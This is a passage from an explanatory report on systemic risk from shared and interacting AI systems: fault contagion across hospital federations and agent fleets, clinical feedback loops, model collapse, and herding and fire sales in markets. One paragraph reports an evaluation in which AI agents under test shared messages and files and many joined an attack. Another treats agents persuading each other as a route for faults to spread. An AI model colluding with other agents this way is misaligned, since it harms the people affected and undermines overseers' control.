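The table assumes a large network whose connections form at random. Real institutions are likely to have more uneven connections, with a few large hospitals or banks that deal with many others. Newman's more general result can be written as

$$R = T\,\frac{\langle k(k-1)\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}$$

where $T$ is the chance of accepting a fault, $k$ is a member's number of connections, and the angle brackets denote an average over all members. Suppose 90% of members have three connections and 10% have 23. The average is still five, but the fraction is now 11.2, because a fault that follows a random connection often arrives at one of the large members, which can pass it on to 22 others. With a 16% chance of acceptance, $R$ is about 1.8 instead of 0.8. The threshold falls from 20% to about 9%.

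*Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a 2014 review, describes an extreme case in which a few members have so many connections that the threshold for spread disappears as the network grows. A federation with a central server is even more extreme, because every member connects to that server.

Other features of real networks reduce the spread. Hospitals in one region may exchange procedures mostly with each other, so a fault keeps arriving at places that already have it. A network of ten hospitals is also too small to have a sharp threshold.

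The calculation also counts each member as either affected or unaffected, but when members average parameters, a fault can affect them to different degrees. A hospital that averages a neighbour's parameters with its own takes in only part of the fault and passes on less. If the hospitals keep exchanging parameters and give each other equal weight, though, they all approach the average that a server would have calculated, so the peer network only delays the fault's spread.

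### Contagion among AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee, whose model also includes the minimum loss from a common shock, use the same equation for contagion in a fleet of AI agents. They call $R$ the branching ratio, and their percolation threshold is the point where it reaches 1. In simulations with 4,000 agents, the size of large outbreaks matched the equation closely. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated agents were connected at random by design. Nagaraj and Lee expect a threshold in other networks too, although its position would differ.

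A fault can also spread by two routes at once. It can pass through a technical connection, such as a shared tool or password, or one agent can persuade another with a message. If an agent affected by either route can then pass the fault on by both, the two values of $R$ add up. With 0.8 from technical connections and 0.4 from messages, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak would reach 31% of the fleet, although each route alone is below the threshold. If an agent that has only been persuaded can only persuade others, the overall $R$ is the larger of the two values, which is 0.8 here, and this fleet avoids a large outbreak.

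The same reasoning applies to a hospital that averages parameters in one network and takes written lessons from another. Reviewers who assess the safety of each network separately could find a value below 1 for both and miss the combined risk.

Nagaraj and Lee expect contagion to be mild among AI triage assistants because the assistants do not directly compromise one another. However, their example is a fleet that runs on one clinical model, and its members do not train on each other's updates. With federated learning, faults could also spread through those updates.

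There is little direct evidence of how AI agents influence one another at scale. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents being tested had shared messages and files and that many had joined an attack, though this happened within one company's evaluation.

### Lessons and programs that agents copy exactly

When agents share exact copies of a faulty program, the hundredth agent to run it gets the same defect as the first. Suppose an agent at a European bank writes a program that reads 03/04 as 3 April. An agent at an American bank finds it in a shared library and runs it on payments marked 03/04, meaning 4 March. The program misdates the payments but finishes without an error message, so the library records another success, which makes other agents more likely to choose the program.

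OpenKAGE, the skill-sharing system for Minecraft agents, has some of these features. A new program becomes available to the whole group during the nightly review in which its author writes it, without another agent confirming that it works. A fault in the program can then reach every agent at once, as with a central server, but it affects only those that call the program. Yuan and colleagues did not test how faults spread. If members kept their own copies instead of running the author's version, each would have to find and replace its copy after the author corrected the program.

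Written lessons can also gain an advantage from early use. When an OpenKAGE agent searches the shared collection, the system starts with the entries closest to the agent's goal, then follows links to related ones. It is more likely to choose entries that earlier searches have used often. An entry's usage count never falls, even if its advice didn't work. The step that merges lessons may catch a mistake, but until it does, a wrong lesson that agents looked up early can be easier to find than a correct one that arrived later.

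## When systems learn from data that other systems have shaped

One hospital's AI system can affect another's even when the two hospitals exchange no parameters, predictions or lessons. This is because an alarm at one hospital can change the patient records that the other uses to train its model.

### Patients who never fell ill

Suppose 1,000 patients at the second hospital have a fast pulse and falling blood pressure, and 300 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The hospital's model flags all 1,000, and doctors give them antibiotics early, which prevents 200 of the 300 cases. The records now show 100 cases of sepsis. A new model trained on these records, without information about the early antibiotics, will estimate the risk for such patients at 10% instead of 30%.

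That estimate is right as long as doctors keep treating these patients early. But if the alarm sounds only when the estimated risk is above 20%, the new model won't trigger it. Doctors will then stop treating early, and the sepsis rate among such patients will return to 300 in 1,000. Retraining on those cases would bring the alarm back, and the retraining after that could remove it again.

The seventh hospital is worse off if it has no alarm and trains its first model on the second hospital's records. The model will estimate its patients' risk at 10% when their real risk is 30%, even though every record is correct and nobody at the second hospital made a mistake.

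Pooling records from many hospitals helps only while few of them use the alarm. Let $r$ be the risk without early treatment, $e$ the share of cases that early treatment prevents, and $s$ the share of patients at hospitals with the alarm. The pooled records then show a risk of

$$r\,(1 - e\,s)$$

In the example, this is 28% if one in ten hospitals uses the alarm and 12% if nine in ten do. It falls below the alarm's threshold of 20% when more than half of the hospitals use the alarm.

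*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success, and the opposite case as a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a model predicts that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. Doctors offer ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients don't receive it and die, and the next model puts their chance of survival at zero. If better machines could now save some of these patients, the records wouldn't show it, because none of them receive ECMO.

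Checking a model's accuracy once it is in use can therefore mislead in both directions. A useful sepsis alarm looks inaccurate because the illness it predicted doesn't occur, while the ECMO model looks accurate because patients die as predicted. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that models can harm patients even while remaining accurate in use.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

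In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this feedback with records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. In their first simulation, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and assumed doctors used it in the next. They changed some of the deaths it correctly predicted into survivals, retrained the model with those changes, and repeated this for the remaining periods.

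After each retraining, the researchers set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths. When doctors prevented just 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining raised false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors (specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27). The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the sepsis example.

The second simulation is closer to the case of two institutions. A model first helped doctors prevent acute kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a separate model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. At the 50% rate, 185 of these patients survived because the kidney model had helped prevent their injuries.

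In the third simulation, both models ran at the same time. When doctors acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed, and the other model's prediction became out of date.

| Simulation | Measure | No effect on care | Low use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining one model | Specificity, averaged over all rounds | 0.60 | 0.48 (5%) | 0.41 (50%) |
| New mortality model after a kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 (5%) | 0.54 (50%) |
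| Both models at once | Share of mortality predictions both correct and still valid | 0.49 | about 0.49 (10%) | 0.35 (75%) |

The percentages in the first two rows are the share of correct warnings that prevented harm, and those in the third row are the share of correct warnings that doctors acted on. The study later appeared in a medical journal, and I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. These are relative losses, so a fall from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%.

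Preventing one correctly predicted death in twenty does a surprising amount of damage, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model rated as low-risk, so they changed 1% of the survivors in this group to deaths. If a tenth of all patients die, neglect adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the warnings prevent. These deaths are hard to predict because the patients looked relatively healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more people. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does damage even without neglect, but the figures above include the effect of neglect.

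Hospitals still have to retrain their models, because patients and treatments change. Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies, leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction and marking those patients in the data. Neither fully restored performance, and both require hospitals to record which predictions doctors acted on. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate the outcome under a stated treatment. For the 1,000 patients, such a model would give a risk of 30% without early antibiotics and 10% with them. Learning this requires data from a randomized trial, or enough information to separate the effect of the treatment from the reasons doctors chose it.

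### Model collapse

I.M. Matters reports that an editorial published with the study compared its results to language models that deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own output. Researchers call this model collapse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites "The curse of recursion" (Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) as a source of the concern, along with a 2024 reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that proposed preventing collapse by accumulating real and artificial data together.

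A simple calculation shows how rare cases can disappear and why keeping the real data helps. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 real records, two of them from patients with a rare disease. A model learns from these records to generate artificial ones, and on average it reproduces every disease at the right frequency. A batch of 1,000 artificial records still has a chance of

$$(1 - 0.002)^{1000} \approx 0.135$$

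of containing no case of the rare disease. A second model that trains only on such a batch can't generate the disease, and neither can any model after it. If each model trains only on the previous model's batch, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 54% after five batches and 71% after ten. A disease that affects 200 of the 1,000 patients is almost certain to survive.

If the hospital keeps the original records and adds each new batch to them, every model trains on the two real cases, so the disease may become rarer in the data but can't disappear from it. Later batches also matter less, since the tenth makes up only one eleventh of the total. Real models may do worse than this calculation suggests, because they can also get the frequencies wrong.

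Keeping real data doesn't solve the sepsis problem in the same way, because all the records in that example are real. Records from before the alarm would still show the 30% risk, but they become less useful as patients and treatments change.

### Slower and more local systems

Acemoglu and colleagues, whose team includes two MIT researchers, study a loop in which an AI system trains on people's beliefs and its output influences those beliefs in turn. In each round, the system's output $a$ and person $i$'s belief $p_i$ change as follows:

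$$a(t+1) = \rho\, a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\, p_j(t) + \beta_i\, a(t)$$

Here $\rho$ is the weight the system keeps on its old output, so a high value means slow updating. $\alpha_i$ is the weight of person $i$ in the training data, $\beta_i$ is that person's reliance on the system, and $T_{ij}$ is the attention person $i$ gives to person $j$. Each person starts with one independent piece of evidence, and everyone eventually agrees. The best result is the plain average of all the evidence.

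Suppose twice as many urban as rural doctors have evidence about a drug, and doctors are five times as likely to be connected to any given colleague in their own group as to one in the other. The urban evidence should get 67% of the weight. Without AI, it gets 76%, because urban doctors pay little attention to rural ones. The table uses Acemoglu and colleagues' formula to show the weight urban evidence gets with AI when the training data represent both groups in proportion to their size.

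| Reliance on the AI system | No AI | Fast updating ($\rho = 0.1$) | Slow updating ($\rho = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in both groups | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| 1% urban, 90% rural | 76% | 81% | 74% |

Fast updating improves the result when both groups rely on the system equally. It makes the result worse when the doctors who rely on the system are mostly rural, because they replace their own conversations with a summary already dominated by urban doctors' opinions.

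Acemoglu and colleagues prove that above a certain speed of updating, practically no choice of training weights improves learning in every situation they consider, though some choices do below that speed. The weights must work for every pattern of reliance and a wide range of social segregation, so a fast system can fail this test and still help in most real situations. With a majority twice the size of the minority, that range includes networks where connections within a group are more than 40 times as likely as connections between groups.

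Slow updating works in the model partly because the system's first output comes from beliefs that people formed before they influenced one another. A very slow system stays close to that first average, much like a hospital that keeps its original records. If it had started from distorted beliefs, it would preserve the distortion. The truth also never changes in the model, so a slow system can't become outdated, but one used in a hospital could miss a new virus.

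The case for local systems comes from a version of the model with two topics, in which each group has direct evidence about only one. Each local system covers one topic and trains only on the beliefs of the group informed about it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two such systems improve learning on both topics, and that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The result depends on knowing which group is informed, and on the global system using the same training weights for both topics. It would not cover a large model that gave rural doctors more weight on farm injuries and urban doctors more weight on air pollution. The paper doesn't test either result on data.

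### How much filtering a stable loop needs

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, examine whether errors in a similar loop grow or die out. They follow the average error among people, $e$, and the AI system's error, $q$:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\big[\alpha(1-\mu)\,e_t + \mu(1-\kappa)\,q_t\big]$$

$$q_{t+1} = \gamma\, q_t + (1-\gamma)\, e_t$$

In this model, $\mu$ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and $\delta$ is the share of errors that people catch or forget in each round. Errors grow by a factor $\alpha$ as people pass them on to one another. A filter removes a share $\kappa$ of the AI system's error before it reaches people, and $\gamma$ is the weight of older data in retraining. The errors die out if the filter removes more than

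$$\kappa^{*} = 1 - \frac{1-\alpha(1-\delta)(1-\mu)}{(1-\delta)\,\mu}$$

The formula doesn't contain $\gamma$. In this model, slower retraining affects how quickly errors grow or fade, but not which of the two happens.

In Bos and Bosi's formula, greater reliance on AI reduces the amount of filtering needed, whenever any is needed, although they conclude that it increases it. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the filter must remove 75% of the AI system's error when AI supplies 20% of people's information, 33% when it supplies 30%, and none when it supplies half. Below about 17%, no filter is strong enough, because errors grow among people even without AI. Bos and Bosi limit their claim to cases where $\alpha(1-\delta)$ is below 1, but in those cases $\kappa^{*}$ is always negative, so the loop is stable without a filter.

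This happens because errors grow when people pass them to one another but not when people first receive them from the AI system, so replacing human sources with AI makes the loop more stable. Getting more information from AI can still increase people's average error if the system keeps making new mistakes. With $\alpha = 1$, $\delta = 0.2$, no filter and a constant AI error of $q$, the average error among people settles at $0.55q$ when AI supplies 30% of their information and $0.71q$ when it supplies 60%.

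### A test on human forecasts

Both theories assume that people absorb an AI system's errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for evidence of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because every forecaster's error depends partly on the same outcome. For example, two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

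To see whether the models' errors had affected people's forecasts, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. He compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards both the models' forecasts and the correct answers. After accounting for the correct answers, he estimated that the crowd moved 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 percentage points between its earlier forecast and theirs. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.27 to 0.73 points, so the effect could be zero.

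The test could easily have missed a real effect. Spiro calculates that it had a 23% chance of detecting one as large as his estimate. He suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for a reliable test, but by the usual calculation, an 80% chance of detection would take about 1,300. Timing is a larger problem. The second forecast came as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the models in the comparison came out later, so forecasters could not have consulted them. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and the site combines their forecasts with a weighted median, which a few people copying a chatbot would barely change.

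Spiro also compared the kinds of questions on which people and models were too confident that an event would happen. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns correlated at 0.87 across five subject areas, which suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with so few subject areas, the change could easily be due to chance.

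## Financial markets, where shared models can move prices together

An investment fund that sells shares by mistake harms other funds by lowering the price of shares they still hold, whereas a hospital that misses a case of sepsis doesn't make patients at other hospitals sicker. When many funds make the same mistake at once, the damage can be much larger than the total they would cause by making it separately.

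Suppose 20 funds use the same model to trade one company's shares. A shock might then pass through the market in five steps:

1. The company reports weak sales, and all 20 funds' systems read the report within seconds.
2. The model gives every fund nearly the same forecast, that the price will fall.
3. Each fund sells shares worth $10 million, for a total of $200 million.
4. Every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, so it falls by 2%.
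5. Some funds that ignored the report now have to sell because the price has fallen.

The last step happens when funds have borrowed money. Suppose ten other funds each hold $100 million of these shares, bought with $20 million of their own money and an $80 million loan. Their lenders let them hold at most five dollars of shares for each dollar of their own. After the 2% fall, each fund's shares are worth $98 million, and $18 million of that is its own. It may now hold only $90 million, so it sells $8 million. Together the ten funds sell $80 million, which lowers the price by another 0.8%. That forces them to sell again, and the price ends up about 3.2% below where it started.

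Economists call this a fire sale. If each fall in the price forces sales that cause a further fall $m$ times as large, the first fall $d$ grows to roughly

$$D = d + md + m^2 d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-m}$$

In the example $m$ is 0.4, and the formula gives 3.3%, which is slightly too high because the funds hold fewer shares after each round. With 25 borrowing funds instead of ten, $m$ would start at 1, and the second fall would be as large as the first. The example leaves out investors who buy when shares look cheap, and in real markets they often stop the process early.

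If the 20 funds used different models, ten might sell while ten bought. Their orders would cancel out, the price would stay the same, and the borrowing funds would not have to do anything. If each fund decided independently, with an even chance of buying or selling, the orders would rarely cancel exactly, but the typical imbalance would be about $45 million, enough to move the price by 0.45% instead of 2%. Correlation has the same effect on variance here as in the hospital example.

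Selling together is sometimes justified. If the weak sales made the company worth 2% less, the first round of selling only brought the price into line with the news. But the further fall of 1.2% happened only because of how other funds had borrowed.

The price would fall by the same amount whether the 20 funds had bought one vendor's model or their systems had learned from one another. A failure at a shared computing provider might instead disconnect firms that normally buy when others sell, so that each $100 million of sales lowered the price by 2% instead of 1%. The same sales would then cause a first fall of 4%, and the next fall would be 80% as large as the first instead of 40%.

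### The losses of August 2007

Something similar happened to quantitative equity funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, in the week of 6 August 2007. Many of these funds owned shares that their rules ranked high and had bet against those ranked low, so that moves in the whole market would hardly affect them. Several lost large sums within a few days, although the main American share indices changed little over the week.

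In *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that at least one large fund had closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash. It sold the shares it favoured, which pushed their prices down, and bought back the shares it had bet against, which pushed their prices up. Both price changes caused losses at every fund with a similar portfolio, and some of those funds then cut their own positions. Much of the loss reversed on 10 August, which fits forced trading better than bad news about the companies. Khandani and Lo inferred this largely from market prices and simulated strategies, without the funds' trading records, so it remains a hypothesis.

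This could happen without a shared model. The funds' strategies were probably similar because they had drawn on the same published research and historical prices. The losses then spread through market prices, without any exchange of parameters. A supervisor watching only the main indices would have seen little wrong.

### Thirty artificial investors

To find out how AI systems might behave in such a situation, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina* (2025), a working paper of the European Central Bank, replaced the investors in a standard economic model with AI agents. The paper gives its authors' views and not the ECB's. In the game, 50 investors each own one share in a mutual fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem it now or stay until later. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry. An investor who stays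 receives

$$\frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}\times 2\theta$$

where $W$ is the number of investors who redeem, and $\theta$ measures the strength of the fund's investments. If $\theta$ is 0.6 and nobody redeems, staying pays 1.20. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, it pays only 0.79. Each investor should therefore stay if the others stay and redeem if they redeem.

This conflict exists only for values of $\theta$ between 0.50 and about 0.76. Below that range, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above it, staying is better.

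Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The first kind used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries actions, records their payoffs, and increasingly chooses the one that has done better. These agents did not know the formula. The second kind were language models, all running on DeepSeek's R1-0528. They read a description of the game and reasoned about what to do.

In one version of the game, the fund always paid the amount in the formula. In another, it could default, because its investments returned 2 with probability $\theta$ and nothing otherwise. The average payment was the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should act identically in both versions.

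| Strength of the fund, $\theta$ | Economic theory | Q-learning, no defaults | Q-learning, possible defaults | Language models, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.50 to 0.76 | All redeem or all stay | All redeem below 0.56, all stay above it | Most redeem | Some redeem, fewer as $\theta$ rises |
| Above 0.76 | All stay | All stay | Most redeem, unless default is impossible | All stay |

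The finding that Q-learning agents abandon a healthy fund therefore applies only when the fund can default. Psychologists call the cause the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

A calculation shows how this happens. Each agent keeps an estimate $Q$ of what staying is worth, and after each attempt it updates the estimate by

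$$Q \leftarrow 0.9\,Q + 0.1 \times \text{payment}$$

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would lower the agent's estimate from 1.6 to 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the agent would start to redeem. The chance that five given attempts all end in default is only 1 in 3,125. But training lasts 500,000 rounds, about 20,000 for each of the 25 values of $\theta$, so such a run is almost certain to occur.

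The agent then has few chances to correct its estimate, because it stays only when it experiments at random, which it does less often as training goes on. The other agents have suffered the same defaults, since the fund defaults for everyone at once. If they all redeem, staying is worth only 1.05 on average. That is still better than redeeming, but a single default is enough to bring an estimate of 1.05 back below 1.

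The 30 agents exchanged no parameters or advice. They made the same mistake because they had the same design and went through the same bad events. How easily this happens depends on the settings. If each new payment counted for 1% of the estimate instead of 10%, it would take 47 defaults in a row to push an estimate of 1.6 below 1. A trading firm would probably also give its system more information about the fund than these agents had.

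The language models had a different problem. In the middle range they disagreed, even though Anand and colleagues sent each one the same instructions in a separate request and set the randomness of its answers as low as possible. When $\theta$ was 0.55, some predicted that the others would stay and stayed too. Others redeemed, either because they assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, or to avoid the worst outcome. On average they calculated that staying stops being worthwhile at 13.6 redemptions, close to the correct figure of 13.3. They disagreed about what the other investors would do, and the instructions gave them no way to decide. Anand and colleagues learned this from the models' written reasoning, which may not be a complete account of how a model reached its decision.

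Thirty copies of one model can split when a decision is finely balanced, so a shared model may not always make every fund sell, as it did with all 20 funds in the fire-sale example. When the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, though, all thirty copies acted the same way.

The results changed when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of $\theta$. All the language models then reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates were below some threshold, which in theory is about 0.57. With $\theta$ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their estimates fell on different sides of the threshold. Someone who knew the rule could have predicted the split approximately, which was impossible before. A later summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), states that this information leads the models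 to take the same action, but it would be more accurate to say that they follow the same rule.

Private estimates also kept the Q-learning agents from all doing the same thing in the version without defaults. With the less accurate estimates, more of them redeemed than theory predicts, but some stayed. Differences in information can therefore limit a run even among agents with the same design.

### Whether language models follow the crowd

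In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market swings, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). Later that year, two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), found contrary evidence in experiments reported in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated classic studies of herd behaviour with language models in place of people, and the models relied more on their own information than on market trends. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could reduce the number of price bubbles caused by investors following one another. Like other Federal Reserve staff papers, this one is preliminary and does not represent the institution's views.

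The models did herd when the instructions explicitly guided them to maximize profit. Herding can be rational. Suppose each investor receives a private tip that a share is good or bad, and each tip is right 70% of the time. The first two investors buy, which shows that both were told the share is good. The third is told it is bad, but two good tips and one bad tip still imply a 70% chance that the share is good, so the third investor should buy too. Everyone after that should also buy, whatever their own tip. If the share is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two tips were both wrong, in which case everyone buys a bad share. In a real market, the price would rise with each purchase, which makes following others less attractive.

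Barr's concern and Hansen and Lee's main result are compatible, because investors can act alike without imitating anyone. The 20 funds in the fire-sale example sold together because they had the same report and the same model, not because they watched one another. An AI adviser that relies on its own information protects the market only if other advisers have different information. A chatbot that ignores the crowd does little good if a million customers ask it about the same news, because its answer can lead them to trade the same way.

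A newer paper, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), found more instability than Hansen and Lee's results might suggest. It placed groups of language-model agents in three simulated settings: a bank that depositors can empty, a borrower whose lenders must decide whether to renew their loans, and a crowdfunding campaign. Each agent's decisions changed the financial conditions that the others faced next. Serious failures developed with models from several families, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble.

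The difference probably lies in the tasks. A depositor who sees others leaving a bank has good reason to leave too, even without believing that the others know something. Instability across model families suggests that switching to another vendor's model wouldn't be enough to prevent a run, since the incentive to leave first comes from the bank's situation.

### A study of 99.5 million holdings

The most precise claim about the size of the danger comes from Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. They say that AI amplifies extreme losses by 18% to 54%, and they present this next to a data set of 99.5 million investment holdings. But they did not measure the losses. They calculated the range from two formulas:

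$$r = \frac{\phi\,\rho\,\beta}{\lambda'} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of institutions that use AI, and $\rho$ measures how similar their systems' signals are. $\beta$ is how much a wrong share price changes the company's real value, for instance by making its loans more expensive. $\lambda'$ measures how far an order moves the price, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the factor by which losses grow.

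The second formula is the same sum as in the fire-sale example, with $r$ in place of $m$. A shared error makes the AI funds sell, the lower price harms the company, and the systems retrain on the new data and sell again. Meng and Chen estimate that $r$ is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would turn an extreme loss of 10% into one of 11.8% to 15.4%. If $\beta$ were zero, prices would be more volatile but losses would not be amplified, just as the fall in the fire-sale example would stop at 2% if nobody had borrowed.

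In the first formula, Meng and Chen divide by $\lambda'$, so a low value increases the risk. But a low $\lambda'$ means that the market can absorb large orders without much change in price, which should make it safer. They describe a fall in $\lambda'$ as a loss of market depth, although by their own definition it is a gain. In the fire-sale example, by contrast, a larger effect of sales on the price makes the spiral worse.

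The estimates that go into the formula are also uncertain:

- **Similarity ($\rho = 0.60$).** The returns of AI-using institutions differed from one another 36% less than those of other institutions. In Meng and Chen's model this percentage equals $\rho^2$, provided that AI systems and human managers make individual errors of similar size.
- **Effect on real value ($\beta = 0.28$).** This comes from how long share prices stayed away from an estimate of companies' underlying value. Meng and Chen acknowledge that prices may also do this while investors are simply learning.
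- **Adoption ($\phi = 0.70$).** They derive this from the growing similarity of institutions' portfolios. That is circular, because AI adoption is supposed to explain the similarity.

These three numbers multiply to about 0.12. To produce the reported range for $r$, $\lambda'$ would have to lie between 0.34 and 0.78, so $r$ also depends heavily on this fourth quantity.

Meng and Chen measured how similar portfolios are using holdings from Form 13F, a quarterly report that large investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their main measure, cosine similarity, is 0 when two managers have no shares in common and 1 when they hold the same shares in the same proportions. Among managers with at least $500 million, average similarity rose from 0.089 in the three years before autumn 2016 to 0.100 in the six years after. Meng and Chen chose that dividing date because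 investment firms began to use deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, around then.

For this comparison, the millions of holdings reduce to 38 quarterly averages. Portfolios change slowly, so neighbouring quarters resemble each other, and the statistical test treats them as more independent than they are. Similarity can also rise without anyone trading. Suppose two managers each hold ten shares in equal amounts and have only one in common, which gives a similarity of 0.10. If the price of that share doubles and the others stay the same, their similarity rises to 0.31. Many managers own shares in large technology companies, which grew enormously in these years. Meng and Chen report further tests that leave out the largest companies or account for index funds, but the basic comparison does neither.

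They also had no direct record of who used AI, so they counted the documents filed with the Commission that mention it. That count rose from 196 in 2013 to more than 10,000 a year by 2021. The annual count has a correlation of 0.55 with portfolio similarity, but any two quantities that rise over the same years tend to be correlated. They report a p-value below 0.01, but a correlation of this size with 12 years of data would normally have a p-value of about 0.06.

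To separate the effect of AI from other causes, Meng and Chen used an instrumental variable, which affects how similar managers' portfolios become only by making the managers more likely to use AI. They calculated it by multiplying the share of a manager's 2013–2015 portfolio in the 50 most widely held stocks by the average portfolio similarity of all the other managers in each quarter. They interpret the first number as openness to technology.

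This instrument could easily predict similarity without AI, because a manager who already held the most popular stocks would come to resemble other managers as those stocks grew in value. Meng and Chen ran six checks and found, for example, that early holdings of popular stocks did not predict similarity before the AI period, and that words such as "blockchain" did not work in place of AI terms. A second instrument, based on the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, gave a consistent result, although it also uses the early holdings of popular stocks. In their equations, the first step predicts a manager's use of AI, but when Meng and Chen discuss the results, they describe it as predicting the manager's similarity to others. If that description is right, the strong result in that step does not show that the instrument predicts AI use.

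Meng and Chen claim only "suggestive causal evidence". Their data show that large managers' portfolios became somewhat more alike, but give only weak evidence that AI was the reason. The data don't test the loss figure, because quarterly holdings can't show how prices and orders affected each other during a crash. The study's figures on movements within the day for the 2010 Flash Crash and the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei index in August 2024 come from its own model.

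One of Meng and Chen's tests examines how AI funds behave under stress. If AI systems share errors, the funds' returns should stay as close together in turbulent periods as in calm ones. If borrowing drives the losses, returns should spread out in turbulent periods as funds sell at different speeds. In turbulent periods, the spread grew by 8% among AI users, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and by 41% among other managers. This matches Meng and Chen's prediction, but there were few turbulent quarters, so the test could easily have missed a real increase among AI users.

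### Official assessments

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from its scientific advisers (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), ranks 11 features of AI that could make financial crises more likely or more severe. The most important is the difficulty of monitoring AI. The second is dependence on a few providers, since one failure could affect many institutions. The third is the use of similar models, which can give institutions the same exposures and amplify market reactions. None of the 11 is about one institution's AI system learning from another's.

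Two other features on the list would make the fire-sale example worse. Fast automated trading leaves less time to interrupt a spiral, and systems that learn from past data may handle an unfamiliar event badly. Cecchetti and colleagues add that the most discussed uses of AI may not be the ones most likely to cause systemic risk.

The ECB made the same distinction between providers and models in 2024. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote that supplier concentration could increase operational risk and create firms that are too big to fail, while widespread adoption could increase herding. They presented these effects as possibilities. The ECB returned to the subject in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), which also covers the wider economy. Meng and Chen count the Bank of England and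 the International Monetary Fund among the institutions that consider AI-driven convergence an emerging concern, citing reports from 2019 and 2024.

Neither the redemption experiment nor the holdings study traces an actual crash to a shared AI model, perhaps partly because nobody collects the necessary information. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on the scarcity of consistent data about AI use, particularly at lightly regulated firms. Anand and colleagues report that machine-learning algorithms account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That figure doesn't show how many of the algorithms are similar, and an algorithm that splits a large order into small pieces poses a different risk from one that decides what to sell.

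There is even less evidence about shared learning in the strict sense. The clearest financial example is Swift's federated fraud detector. If it failed, it would block legitimate payments or let fraudulent ones through, but it wouldn't directly cause anyone to sell shares. Trading firms have strong reasons not to join a similar network, since a strategy loses value when competitors copy it. In 2024, the trading firm Jane Street sued a rival, Millennium, accusing two former Jane Street employees of taking a strategy with them.

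Trading systems can learn from one another without their owners' consent, because they train on market prices. If one fund's model sells a share and the share's price falls, that fall becomes part of other funds' training data. This is the retraining loop in Meng and Chen's theory, and a fund can't leave it by refusing to share its model's parameters.

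## Hospitals, where one model serves many sites

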